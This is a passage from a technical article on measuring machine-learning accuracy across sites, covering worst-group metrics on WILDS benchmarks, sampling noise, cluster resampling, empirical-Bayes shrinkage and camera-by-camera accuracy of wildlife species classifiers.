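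On iWildCam's test cameras, Fish had higher accuracy (63.2% to 63.0%) but lower macro F1 (24.2 to 25.1). The accuracy gap is smaller than the variation between training runs with different random seeds, so it is best treated as a tie. The reversal is clearer on the cameras set aside for tuning, where Fish had higher accuracy (58.0% to 55.8%) but lower macro F1 (25.8 to 27.7). Shi and colleagues suggest that Fish is worse at recognising rarer species. Consistent with this, weighted F1, which gives common species more weight, rose from 62.4 to 64.0 with Fish on the test cameras. They used an earlier release of iWildCam, so these figures are not comparable with the 71.6% in the table above.

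Koh and colleagues report a similar case with Group DRO, a training method designed to protect the worst camera by concentrating on whichever training site currently has the highest error. On iWildCam, its accuracy was about the same as that of standard training (72.7% against 71.6%, again within the variation between seeds), but its macro F1 was much lower (23.9 against 31.0) because it did badly on rare species.

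The choice of score matters even within a single training run. Teams save copies of a model as it trains and keep the one that does best on the tuning data. On iWildCam, the copy Irie and colleagues chose for its accuracy had an accuracy of 66.6% and a macro F1 of 36.6, while the copy chosen for its macro F1 had an accuracy of 64.1% and a macro F1 of 38.3. The accuracy gap disappeared on the test cameras, so some of it was probably luck.

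Better tuning can also remove a conflict between scores. On FMoW, Fish had a higher worst-region accuracy than the published baseline (34.6% against 32.3%) but a lower average (51.8% against 53.0%). Irie and colleagues then retrained the baseline with smaller batches and a higher learning rate, and saved the model more often. The retrained baseline was level with Fish in the worst region, at 34.8%, and clearly ahead on average, at 55.6%.

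### What recent papers report

In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to give cameras equal weight without letting the smallest ones dominate. Their method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each training camera. For a new camera, it compares the unlabelled photographs with those from the training cameras and relies most on the classifiers from cameras with similar photographs.

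They argue that raw worst-camera accuracy on iWildCam is too brittle to use, because some cameras have only a handful of photographs and one mistake can decide the score. They therefore average over the set $\mathcal{G}_{50}$ of test cameras with at least 50 images:

$$\mathrm{FiltAvg} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}_{50}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}_{50}} \mathrm{acc}_g$$

This keeps 35 of the 48 test cameras. The table compares LADDER with standard training and with ARM-CML, an earlier method that also uses unlabelled photographs from the new camera to adjust its predictions.

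| Method | Pooled accuracy | Filtered camera average | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 42.3 | 33.3 | 11.2 |
| ARM-CML | 54.1 | 49.5 | 14.7 |
| LADDER | 61.7 | 50.0 | 11.6 |

All three scores are low partly because the setup is harder, with only 64 training cameras. LADDER leads ARM-CML by 7.6 points on pooled accuracy but by only 0.5 on the filtered average, which is within the variation between seeds. The filter cannot explain the difference, because the 13 cameras it drops have at most 49 photographs each and together make up about 1.5% of the test set. LADDER's advantage must therefore come mostly from the cameras with the most photographs. A reserve with a typical camera has little reason to prefer LADDER, and one that cares about rare species has a reason to choose ARM-CML.

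The filter excludes more than a quarter of the cameras. A camera may have few photographs because animals seldom pass it, and such places can matter to conservationists. Jiang and colleagues still found the worst-camera score "nearly degenerate" when they restricted it to cameras with more photographs.

These benchmarks have no common default score, though recent papers tend to report several. For FMoW, Jiang and colleagues report pooled accuracy, the average over regions, accuracy in the worst region and the drop from in-distribution accuracy. *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) reports the overall average and the worst-group score for each of four sets of images with known locations. Neither paper's main results include a percentile or the mean of a worst fraction.

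### Are worst-site scores too pessimistic?

A worst-site score can rank a model that is mediocre everywhere above one that is accurate at almost every site. If one model scores 51% at all 48 cameras and another scores 95% at 47 of them and 50% at the last, the first has the better worst-site score, but few people would choose to install it. The score also does not account for how many people each site serves. In the three-site example, it ranks the second model, with a pooled accuracy of 54.2%, above the fifth, with 69.8%.

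The objection about numbers is fair, but it also applies to pooled accuracy, because a site's share of the test images may differ greatly from its share of the people affected. Koh and colleagues suggest that FMoW has few images from Africa because of biased sampling or a lack of data on infrastructure and land. Neither has much to do with how many people live there. A team that cares about the number of people served can weight each site's score by that number. If site C served 60% of the people and sites A and B 20% each, the weighted score would fall from 52.0% to 49.6% between the first model and the last, even though pooled accuracy rose by more than 20 points.

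Protecting the worst site sometimes lowers average accuracy very little. Crasto and Rolf compared 17 methods on FMoW, several of which give the model the coordinates of each image. Standard training had the highest average accuracy, 67.1%, and the lowest worst-region accuracy, 47.6%. The method with the highest worst-region accuracy reached 55.8% on that measure and 66.6% on average, a gain of 8.2 points and a loss of 0.5. But training to improve the worst site doesn't always work. In Koh and colleagues' experiments on FMoW, Group DRO did slightly worse than standard training both on average and in the worst region.

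A low score may also mean that a site's data is hard to classify, rather than that the model was poorly trained for that site. Koh and colleagues tested this on FMoW by replacing half of the training images with an equal number of later ones, from 2013 to 2018. Worst-region accuracy rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, so much of the shortfall came from the training data rather than the difficulty of the images. They could not run a comparable test on CivilComments, where some groups are too small to train on. Part of the gap there may be due to people disagreeing more about whether a comment is toxic when it mentions certain identities.

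A team can also use worst-site accuracy as a minimum requirement instead of ranking models by it. The team rules out every model that falls below an agreed accuracy at any site, then picks the one with the highest pooled accuracy from the rest. With a minimum of 45% in the three-site example, the first three models qualify and the team would choose the third, which has a pooled accuracy of 59.4%.

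## Telling real differences between sites from small-sample noise

A minimum accuracy for every site is useful only if the team can measure accuracy well at each one, but half the cameras in iWildCam have 194 photographs or fewer. A model's true accuracy at a camera is the share of photographs it would get right if that camera supplied an unlimited number. If that share is $p$, the score on $n$ independent photographs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and about 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of $p$. At a true accuracy of 75%, this 1.96-standard-error margin is 6 percentage points for 194 photographs and 19 percentage points for 20 photographs.

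### The lowest score among equal cameras

Suppose a model's true accuracy is exactly 75% at each of 48 cameras, and each camera has 194 photographs. The worst camera would still score about 68% and the best about 82%, because the lowest of 48 random draws from a normal curve lies on average 2.2 standard errors below the mean, and the highest lies equally far above it. With 20 photographs per camera, the expected worst score is 52%. In both cases the worst camera's low score is due to chance, and a new batch of its photographs would average 75%.

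Sampling noise biases worst-domain accuracy downwards, and the bias grows as sites become smaller or more numerous. It also biases measures of unevenness upwards. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) found this effect in the gap between the best and worst groups, the largest deviation from the average and the variance between groups. Software for auditing models tends to report such measures without allowing for this bias. A team may then retrain a model to close a gap that doesn't exist, and lose accuracy everywhere.

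### Bursts, slides and effective sample size

The margins above treat every photograph as a separate trial. But camera traps fire in bursts, and a model tends to get ten frames of the same impala in the same light all right or all wrong. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures this tendency. It is 0 if frames from one burst are no more alike than frames from different bursts, and 1 if a whole burst always shares one outcome. For $n$ photographs in bursts of $m$, the *effective sample size* is

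$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

which is the number of independent photographs that would measure accuracy equally well. With 200 photographs in bursts of 10 and $\rho = 0.5$, it is 36, and the margin at 75% accuracy widens from 6 points to 14.

Tissue slides are a more extreme case because each one yields thousands of patches. If the 85,054 patches from Camelyon17's test hospital were independent, the margin around the baseline's 70.3% accuracy would be 0.3 points. But with only ten slides of equal size, a correlation of just 0.1 within each slide would cut the effective sample size to about 100 and widen the margin to 9 points.

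Cluster resampling corrects the interval without requiring a value for $\rho$. The team draws whole clusters at random, with replacement, until it has as many as it started with. It keeps every photograph in each cluster it draws and computes the accuracy. The team repeats this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the accuracies form the interval. The clusters are bursts if the team wants to measure accuracy at one camera, and cameras if it wants to predict accuracy across a region where it will install new ones.

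Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, applied this method to four species-recognition models, using photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi and resampling 5,632 clusters 1,000 times. DeepFaune-SSA, a model for sub-Saharan animals, was 90.1% accurate on 27,678 photographs, with an interval from 89.4% to 90.8%, twice as wide as the formula for independent photographs would give. SpeciesNet, a global model, was 53.0% accurate, and its interval, from 50.3% to 55.7%, was 4.6 times as wide as the formula's. The photographs therefore gave as much precision as about 7,000 independent ones for DeepFaune-SSA and about 1,300 for SpeciesNet. Errors are more clustered when a model does well at some cameras and badly at others, and SpeciesNet's accuracy fell to 34.2% on the Malawian photographs.

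The Namibian photographs had no camera labels, so Fergus resampled image sequences there instead of cameras. DeepFaune-SSA's interval for Namibia is 1.3 times as wide as the simple formula's, compared with 1.7 times for Kenya and 2.5 for Malawi. The Namibian interval is probably too narrow, because sequences from the same camera also resemble each other.

Ignoring clusters can change a study's conclusion as well as its margins of error. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, reanalysed the errors of five commercial speech-recognition systems on 4,282 audio snippets to test whether the combination of race and gender affected the error rate beyond the separate effects of each. They found strong evidence that it did (p below 0.001) when they treated the snippets as independent. But the snippets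 came from only 105 speakers, and when they first averaged the error rates across each speaker's snippets, that evidence disappeared, while the separate effects of race and gender remained.

With only ten slides, resampling gives an unstable interval that tends to be too narrow. It also leaves out the variation between training runs. Koh and colleagues trained their iWildCam baseline three times, and its accuracy on the new cameras had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across the runs. That is more than ten times the standard error that the simple formula gives for 42,791 photographs.

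### Is the spread between sites real?

A sensible analysis starts with a confidence interval for each site's accuracy. The simple margin of error fails for small samples and extreme scores. For example, it would be zero for a camera with 20 correct answers out of 20. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval contains every accuracy that an exact binomial test would not reject, and it covers the true accuracy at least 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is usually a little narrower, and its coverage is close to 95% on average. *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) uses Wilson intervals for a language model's accuracy on small groups of questions.

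| Correct answers | Score | Wilson interval | Clopper-Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 21–100% | 3–100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84–100% | 83–100% |
| 10 of 20 | 50% | 30–70% | 27–73% |
| 97 of 194 | 50% | 43–57% | 43–57% |

Both intervals assume independent photographs. Where bursts matter, the team can put the effective sample size into the formula or resample bursts.

The next step is to test whether the site scores vary more than chance allows. Cochran's Q adds up the squared deviations from the mean, each divided by that site's sampling variance $\sigma_d^2$:

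$$Q = \sum_d \frac{(\mathrm{acc}_d - \overline{\mathrm{acc}})^2}{\sigma_d^2}$$

If all $D$ sites have the same true accuracy, Q averages about $D-1$. For 48 sites, it exceeds 64 only 5% of the time.

Suppose the scores at 48 cameras average 75%, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points. If each camera has 194 photographs, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and Q is 536, so the cameras clearly differ. If each has only 20 photographs, noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 9.7 points, and Q is 55, which noise alone could explain. A bar chart of the scores could look the same in both cases.

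When many sites have only a few photographs, Q is unreliable and a beta-binomial model works better. It assumes that each site's true accuracy comes from a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0% and 100%, and that the number of correct answers at the site follows a binomial distribution with that accuracy. The test is whether a beta distribution with some width fits the data better than a single accuracy shared by every site.

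A significant test says that differences exist but not how large they are. Lum and colleagues show that the variance of the observed scores equals, on average, the true variance between sites plus the mean sampling variance. Subtracting the noise gives an estimate of the true variance $\tau^2$:

$$\hat\tau^2 = \max\!\Big(0,\; s^2 - \frac{1}{D}\sum_d \sigma_d^2\Big)$$

Here $s^2$ is the variance of the observed scores. *Artificial Intelligence/Operations Research Workshop 2 Report Out* (2023) credits the correction to Cochran, who introduced it in 1954. In the example with 194 photographs per camera, $s^2$ is 110 and the noise is about 10, so the true standard deviation $\tau$ is about 10 points. With 20 photographs per camera, the noise is 94 and $\tau$ is about 4 points.

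Bursts affect this estimate too. If the 194 photographs carry only as much information as 35 independent ones, the noise variance rises from 10 to 53, $\tau$ falls to 7.6 points and Q falls to 97. Ignoring the bursts would therefore overstate the differences between cameras.

Resampling to get an interval for $\tau$ adds more sampling noise to the noise already in the observed scores. In the example, the variance between cameras in a resample would average about 120 instead of 110. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract the noise twice and call the result a "double-corrected" estimator. On a standard census dataset, uncorrected measures showed significant differences in a model's performance between demographic groups, but the differences were no longer significant after the correction.

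### Shrinking small sites towards the mean

Once a team knows the true spread, it can improve the estimate for each site. A score of 40% from 20 photographs could reflect a bad camera, bad luck or some of each. *Shrinkage* moves the score towards the mean of all sites, and moves it further when the site's own data are weaker. The standard formula, called empirical Bayes because it estimates the spread from the data, is

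$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_d = \overline{\mathrm{acc}} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_d^2}\,(\mathrm{acc}_d - \overline{\mathrm{acc}})$$

Let the mean be 75% and $\tau$ be 10 points. For a camera with 20 photographs, $\sigma_d^2$ is 94 in squared points, so the camera's own score has a weight of 100/(100 + 94), or 0.52. A score of 40% becomes 75 − 0.52 × 35, which is about 57%. The same score at cameras of other sizes gives these estimates:

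| Photographs | Weight on the camera's own score | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 68% |
| 20 | 0.52 | 57% |
| 194 | 0.91 | 43% |
| 8,494 | 1.00 | 40% |

For a camera with 20 photographs, the beta-binomial model gives almost the same estimate, 56%. In effect, it adds about 18 imaginary photographs to each camera, three quarters of them classified correctly. Across many cameras with 20 photographs each, shrinkage reduces the typical error from 9.7 points to 7.0.

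The gains from shrinkage vary on real data. Fogliato and colleagues estimated language models' accuracy on separate topics by shrinking each score towards a regression model's prediction instead of towards a single mean. Compared with using the raw scores, this reduced the mean squared error by about 30% on average and made the intervals about 20% narrower. When every topic had the same number of questions, the typical reduction in error was 19% with 10 questions per topic, 16% with 20 and 14% with 50. On a collection of text-generation tasks with mostly large groups, the raw scores were slightly better.

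Herlihy and colleagues sampled 5,000 hospital admissions of diabetes patients and divided them into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Eight groups had fewer than ten admissions. Their regression method, empirical Bayes and an older form of shrinkage were all much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups. The regression method also produced intervals up to 20% narrower that contained the true value about as often as they should. The earlier method in *Model-based metrics* (2021), which borrows information from similar groups, produced intervals that contained the true value too rarely.

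A team can also borrow results from other users of the same model. In *SureMap*, Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) took an income-prediction model trained on Californian census data and estimated its error in 50 other states and territories for groups defined by race, sex and age. With a tenth of the data, borrowing from the other states halved the error in these estimates in a typical state and improved them in all but two. The method needs only each group's average and size, so nature reserves could use it without sharing their photographs.

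### Testing 48 sites at once

If a team tests each of 48 equally good sites at the 5% level, it should expect two or three false alarms, and the chance of at least one is 91%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. In the example, a camera with 194 photographs would then count as different from 75% only if its accuracy was below about 65%, and a camera with 20 only if no more than 7 were classified correctly. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged sites, which suits a first screening.

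*From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* (2026), a study of health data, notes that such corrections change thresholds or widen intervals but don't change the estimates. The camera that scored 40% is still reported as 40%. Shrinkage does change the estimates, so it also makes people less likely to read too much into extreme scores. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) lists such overinterpretation among the main difficulties of subgroup analysis in clinical trials, and cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that shrunken estimates can predict results better than standard ones.

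### The same steps for slopes

A per-domain slope can also be negative by chance. In the three-site example, accuracy at site C fell by one point for each one-point rise in ID accuracy. If C had supplied only 20 photographs, each model's score there would have a standard error of about 11 points. If the five models' errors were also independent, the slope would have a standard error of 0.7, so the slope of −1.0 would be compatible with no trend.

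But the errors are not independent, because all the models classify the same photographs. If the batch happens to be hard, every model loses a similar amount, which lowers the whole line without tilting it. The slope changes only when the batch contains too many photographs that favour strong models or too many that favour weak ones. As Kaplun and colleagues found, the chance of a correct answer rises with overall accuracy on many images and falls on others. Let $b_i$ be this slope for photograph $i$. The site's slope is then roughly the average of $b_i$ over its photographs, and its standard error satisfies

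$$\mathrm{SE}(b_d)^2 \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(b_i)}{n_{\text{eff}}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{res}}^2}{\sum_j (x_j - \bar x)^2}$$

where $x_j$ is the ID accuracy of model $j$ and $\sigma_{\text{res}}$ is the scatter of individual models around the site's line. Testing more models reduces only the second term. If $b_i$ has a standard deviation of 2, the first term alone gives a standard error of 0.45 for 20 photographs, whether the team tests 5 models or 500. With 500 models, a scatter of 10 points and a standard deviation of 7 points in ID accuracy, an ordinary regression would report a standard error of 0.06. The trend at a tiny site would look precise when it was not.

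The team can get a better interval by resampling the site's bursts, keeping all the models' answers to each photograph together, and refitting the line each time. If many of the models are variants of a few designs, the team should resample the designs as well. Scores of 0% and 100% are infinite on the probit scale, so at small sites fitting a probit regression to the counts of correct answers is safer.

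The team can then estimate the true spread of slopes as before. Suppose the slopes at 48 cameras average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and each has a standard error of 0.5. Subtracting the noise variance leaves a true standard deviation of about 0.62. If the slopes are normally distributed, about five cameras would appear to have a falling trend, but only two or three would really have one. A camera with a measured slope of −0.6 and a standard error of 0.45 has a shrunken slope close to zero, with an interval from about −0.8 to 0.7. If its standard error were 0.14, the shrunken slope would be −0.5, and the decline would be hard to dismiss.

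Q requires more care here than with accuracies. The usual threshold assumes that errors at different cameras are unrelated, which may not hold because the same models appear at every camera, so a quirk of one design can change the slopes of many lines at once.

### When a small site really is failing

All these precautions make it harder to detect a real failure. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 75% at most cameras but 50% at one camera with 20 photographs. A separate test at the 5% level would flag that camera 59% of the time. The Bonferroni correction reduces this to 13%. Q does little better. With 47 cameras at 75% and one at 50%, all with 20 photographs, it averages about 54, well below the threshold of 64.

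An inconclusive result is not evidence that a site is fine. Herlihy and colleagues compared how often their diabetes model missed patients in different groups who were later readmitted. They found no detectable differences, but the intervals were so wide that they concluded the samples were too small, not that the groups were equal.

Leaving small groups out hides their failures completely. The main national school assessment in the United States publishes a group's average only if it tested at least 62 students from the group. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) reports that in some years more than 40 states had no published average for American Indian and Alaska Native students. The 50-image filter of Jiang and colleagues similarly hides failures at cameras with few images.

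Shrinkage keeps small sites in the report but can make a bad one look acceptable. If the true accuracy of the camera that scored 40% is also 40%, shrinkage increases the typical error of its estimate from 11 points to 18, even though it reduces the average error across all cameras. If the minimum requirement is 45%, the camera fails on its raw score but passes on its shrunken estimate of 57%. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method is biased towards "less disparity" and could make a model seem fairer than it is. They recommend checking confidence intervals alongside the estimates.

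Those intervals can mislead too. Yavuz and Kaplan simulated school test scores and estimated the averages of small groups. A standard model that shrinks every state's estimate by the same rule had average errors of about 5 points when the states were similar and 7 when they were not, compared with about 11 for their more flexible model. But the standard model's 95% intervals contained the true average only 72% of the time when the states were similar and 50% when they were not. The flexible model's intervals contained it 93% of the time in both cases. Fogliato and colleagues guarantee 95% coverage only on average over all groups, so their intervals could miss more often for the group a reader cares about.

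Shrinking each site's estimate towards the average of similar sites reduces the damage. If forest cameras average 50%, the estimate for a forest camera with few images should move towards 50%, not towards an overall mean that waterhole cameras dominate. This requires a record of each camera's habitat and enough forest cameras to estimate their average.

A team can also require strong evidence that a model works at a site before accepting it there. *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies* accepts a group of patients for a policy only if the estimated probability that the policy benefits them is at least 90%. A reserve could similarly require a probability of at least 90% that accuracy at a camera is above 60%. Even after shrinkage, the camera that scored 40% on 20 photographs has a probability of about 33%, so it clearly fails. But a camera with no test photographs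 would pass, at 93%, because its estimate comes entirely from the other cameras. The rule therefore also needs to require a minimum number of test photographs from each camera.

If the answer matters, the team should label more photographs from the camera whose accuracy is in doubt. At an accuracy of 75%, a margin of error of 10 points requires 72 independent photographs, and a margin of 5 points requires 288. The photographs should come from as many separate bursts as possible, because nine more frames of the same impala add very little information.

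## Accuracy camera by camera in wildlife images

Chance explains part of the variation in accuracy between cameras, but some differences remain however many photographs a team labels. A camera trap stays in one place, so the same trees and rocks appear in all its pictures. Its height and angle determine whether an animal appears whole or as a flank filling half the frame. At night some cameras use infrared light, which produces grey images, and others use a white flash. The mix of species also differs between sites. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) studied 20 cameras in one region, the American Southwest, to keep the wildlife consistent, yet the mix still varied from camera to camera.

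### The background as a clue

Because each camera has its own background and its own mix of animals, a model can learn to link the two. If nine in ten photographs from a camera beside a stream show raccoons, a model that recognises the stream and answers "raccoon" will be right on 90% of other photographs from that camera, even if it ignores the animal. This shortcut raises ID accuracy because the ID test set comes from the same cameras. The same answer is usually wrong at a similar stream where most of the animals are deer.

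In an example from Beery and colleagues, a commercial image-tagging service correctly labelled a cow in a pasture with 99% confidence, but its top five tags for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and no animal.

For its main experiment, "Recognition in Terra Incognita" trained a classifier on 13,553 images from ten cameras. It tested the classifier on photographs that the same cameras took on other days, and on 23,275 photographs from nine new cameras. It then repeated the test with the photographs cropped to the animals, which removes most of the background.

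| Input to the model | Error at training cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping halved the error at new cameras, but it also more than halved the error at familiar ones, probably because the animal fills more of the picture. The error at new cameras was still more than twice as high as at familiar ones. The experiment therefore shows a large loss of accuracy at new cameras, but not how much of it the background causes, because crops keep some of the background as well as the lighting and camera angle.

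Training on more photographs from the same ten cameras did little to improve accuracy at new cameras. Accuracy on cropped animals there was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half, and 83.4% with all of them.

Detecting animals transferred to new cameras better than identifying their species. One detector's mean average precision, a score that combines precision and recall across confidence thresholds, fell only from 77.1% to 70.2% at new cameras. When the team used the most confident detection in each burst, the score fell from 84.8% to 84.1%. In many current systems, a general detector such as MegaDetector finds the animal, and a separate classifier identifies the species from the cropped image.

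Other early results also show a drop at new locations, though its size varies. In a study of Canadian parks by Schneider and colleagues (cited in Fergus, 2026, *Standing on Open Shoulders*), the best model was right 95.6% of the time at places it had trained on, but only 68.7% at new ones. On iWildCam, the standard baseline lost only about four points of accuracy, although its macro F1 fell by a third. That baseline trained on 243 cameras instead of ten, and Beery and colleagues had expected the gap to narrow with many more training cameras. The large share of empty frames in iWildCam also makes the accuracies hard to compare.

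All these figures pool the new cameras, so they leave open how unevenly the errors fell.

### One model at 546 cameras

Much larger collections now make it possible to see how accuracy varies from camera to camera. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamTrap, a benchmark built from 17 public datasets. It has 546 cameras, each with more than 1,000 usable photographs over at least six months.

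They tested BioCLIP 2, a model that was trained on images and text about living things and can recognise more than 800,000 species. It compares a photograph with the names of candidate species and picks the closest match. They gave it no local training, only a list of the species expected at each camera.

The score was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the model's accuracies on each species. At a camera where nine photographs in ten show deer, a model that always predicts "deer" has 90% plain accuracy but at most 50% balanced accuracy. The team calculated this score for successive periods of about 30 days, or longer if a camera took few photographs, and averaged the results for each camera.

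BioCLIP 2 averaged 84.3% accuracy across all the cameras, but it scored above 90% at 161 of them and between 50% and 80% at 162. At a reserve with similar cameras, any one camera would have about a three in ten chance of being in the lower group.

Chance is unlikely to account for most of this spread. Even with only 60 independent test photographs, the measured accuracy of a camera with a true accuracy of 75% would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Chance error of that size could move a camera's measured accuracy across the 80% line, but would rarely raise it from 70% to above 90%.

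The test conditions were also favourable. At ten randomly chosen cameras, BioCLIP 2 averaged 82.5% when it chose from a list of local species, but 37.8% when it chose from all 1,096 classes in the benchmark. The main results also leave out any species with fewer than ten photographs in a period. Including these rare species, still with the local lists, lowered the average at the ten cameras to 73.1%. A reserve therefore needs a good species list before it can expect scores like those in the main results, and accuracy may still be lower for its rarest animals.

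### When local training lowers accuracy

If a camera scores 60%, the obvious remedy is to label some of its photographs and train the model on them. Jeon and colleagues tested this under the conditions a reserve would face. After each period they trained BioCLIP 2 on all the labelled photographs from that camera so far, and then tested it on the next period. They tabulated the results for 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of starting accuracies. Seven of them appear here, with balanced accuracy in percent:

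| Camera | No local training | Plain fine-tuning on past data | Improved recipe on past data | Improved recipe on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 97.7 | 73.6 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| C5 | 86.1 | 46.7 | 79.4 | 87.8 |
| C6 | 84.3 | 33.3 | 79.2 | 91.5 |
| C12 | 73.8 | 50.0 | 70.1 | 88.5 |
| C16 | 66.0 | 11.4 | 76.6 | 83.9 |
| C17 | 62.2 | 61.7 | 88.9 | 93.8 |
| C20 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 82.6 | 93.4 |
| **Mean of all 20** | **75.8** | **53.2** | **82.2** | **90.4** |

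Plain fine-tuning, which adjusts all the model's weights, lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras. Jeon and colleagues blame uneven data and change over time.

The data are uneven because a camera photographs only the animals that pass it. On average, a camera's two most common species supply about 71% of its photographs. They have about 4,500 photographs, compared with about 49 for the two rarest. Training on such data biases the model towards the common species, and balanced accuracy penalises this heavily. To separate this problem from change over time, the team also trained on labelled photographs from every period and tested on other photographs from the same periods. Even then, plain fine-tuning did worse than no local training at 214 of the 546 cameras.

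Change over time makes the task harder still. Vegetation grows, the light changes with the seasons, and animals migrate. The team measured the change in the mix of species between consecutive periods. If $s_{c,t}$ is the share of species $c$ among the photographs in period $t$, and there are $T$ periods, the measure is

$$\mathrm{TCDS} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_c |s_{c,t} - s_{c,t-1}|$$

The measure of change in a camera's species mix is 0 if the mix never changes and 2 if consecutive periods have no species in common. One camera scored 0.12 and another 0.77. At the second camera, about 39% of the photographs in a typical period would have to show a different species to match the mix in the next period. The measure does not cover changes in the background.

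The improved recipe combines two techniques. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, which preserves more of the model's general knowledge. Balanced softmax changes the quantity that training minimises. If $\eta_c$ is the model's score for species $c$, $n_c$ is the number of training photographs of that species and $y$ is the correct species, the loss is

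$$-\log\frac{n_y\, e^{\eta_y}}{\sum_c n_c\, e^{\eta_c}}$$

The counts already favour common species during training, so there is no need for the scores to favour them too. After training, the model uses only the scores. In a separate test on 20 cameras, with training data from all periods, plain fine-tuning had a mean accuracy of 85.9%. Adding either technique alone changed this by less than a percentage point, but adding both raised it to 90.3%.

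With training only on past data, the recipe raised mean accuracy across the 20 cameras in the table from 75.8% to 82.2%. Accuracy fell at five of them, by between 1.0 and 6.7 points, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. All of the average gain came from the eight cameras with the lowest starting accuracy, which improved by 16 points on average. The other twelve barely changed on average, partly because some had little room to improve. A reserve whose camera already has 85% accuracy can expect much less than the average gain from local training, and may lose accuracy.

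At 72 of the 546 cameras, the model did worse with local training than without it, even with the improved recipe and data from every period. Accuracy fell by more than ten points at six of them, which the team traced to large differences between the training and test photographs, such as mostly daytime images in one set and mostly night images in the other. Local training could also make the model worse at recognizing rare species. At the ten cameras where the team put rare species back into the test, the model trained with the improved recipe on all periods scored 66.8%, compared with 73.1% without local training.

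Even at a single camera, an update can help in one month and hurt in another. The team collected update decisions from 80 cameras. In half of these decisions, updating the model improved accuracy in the next period. In the other half, accuracy averaged 65.3% with the update and 86.2% without it. Simple rules based on the model's confidence or on image similarity gave the right decision only about half the time. Confidence also did not reliably predict at which cameras the model would do well without any local training.

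### Results by region and country

Other studies from 2026 compare several models across a few places. In *SATOYAMACT*, Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) collected 12,642 cropped animal images, about three quarters of them infrared night images, from three areas of Japan where farmland and woodland meet. They trained models on two areas and tested them on the third, using five common species. The table gives accuracy in percent for each test area. A frozen model keeps its original weights, and only a simple classifier on top of it learns from the new data.

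| Model | Mie | Wakayama | Shizuoka |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP, frozen | 83.9 | 59.3 | 81.6 |
| BioCLIP, fine-tuned | 86.1 | 62.8 | 93.4 |
| ImageNet transformer, fine-tuned | 88.4 | 72.5 | 95.7 |
| DINOv2, frozen | 97.5 | 80.3 | 95.5 |

All four models are least accurate in Wakayama, scoring 16 to 27 points below their mean for the other two areas. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that the difficulty lies in the data and that better models cannot remove it. The gap persists, but their table also shows accuracy in Wakayama rising by 21 points from the weakest model to the strongest, more than in either of the other areas.

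The Mie images are photographs and the others come from video, which complicates the comparison. But when the team used only video, frozen BioCLIP still scored 53.1% at Wakayama and 83.6% at Shizuoka. Night images account for some of the difficulty in general. A model trained to recognise sika deer in daytime colour images found 63% of the deer in infrared images, while one trained on infrared images found 75% of the deer in daytime images.

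Within Wakayama, the team also held out one camera position at a time. These are the five positions with the most images:

| Position | BioCLIP, frozen | ImageNet transformer, fine-tuned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper broadleaf wood | 66.1 | 86.6 | 20.5 |
| Middle broadleaf wood | 63.3 | 92.7 | 29.4 |
| Lower broadleaf wood | 61.4 | 86.0 | 24.6 |
| Conifer wood | 57.5 | 78.4 | 20.9 |
| Field | 47.2 | 90.7 | 43.5 |

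Switching to the stronger model improved accuracy twice as much in the field as in the conifer wood, and the field camera went from worst to second best of the five cameras. A team that had tested only the weaker model would have focused on the wrong camera. The field figures are less certain than the rest, though, because two experts who independently labelled a sample of images agreed least often there.

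In Africa, Fergus's regional model was almost equally accurate in three countries: 89.4% in Kenya, 91.3% in Namibia and 89.7% in Malawi. A single-stage detector trained on the same regional data scored 54.2%, 64.3% and 48.8%, mainly because it missed about a quarter of the animals. Accuracy therefore need not fall much in a new country, but each national figure still pools many cameras and could hide failures at some of them.

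Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. SpeciesNet did much worse than the regional model, but Fergus counted broad answers such as "bovidae family" as wrong, because a ranger waiting for an alert about buffalo needs to know the species. Across the three countries, SpeciesNet named a species in 57% of images and was right in 93.6% of those.

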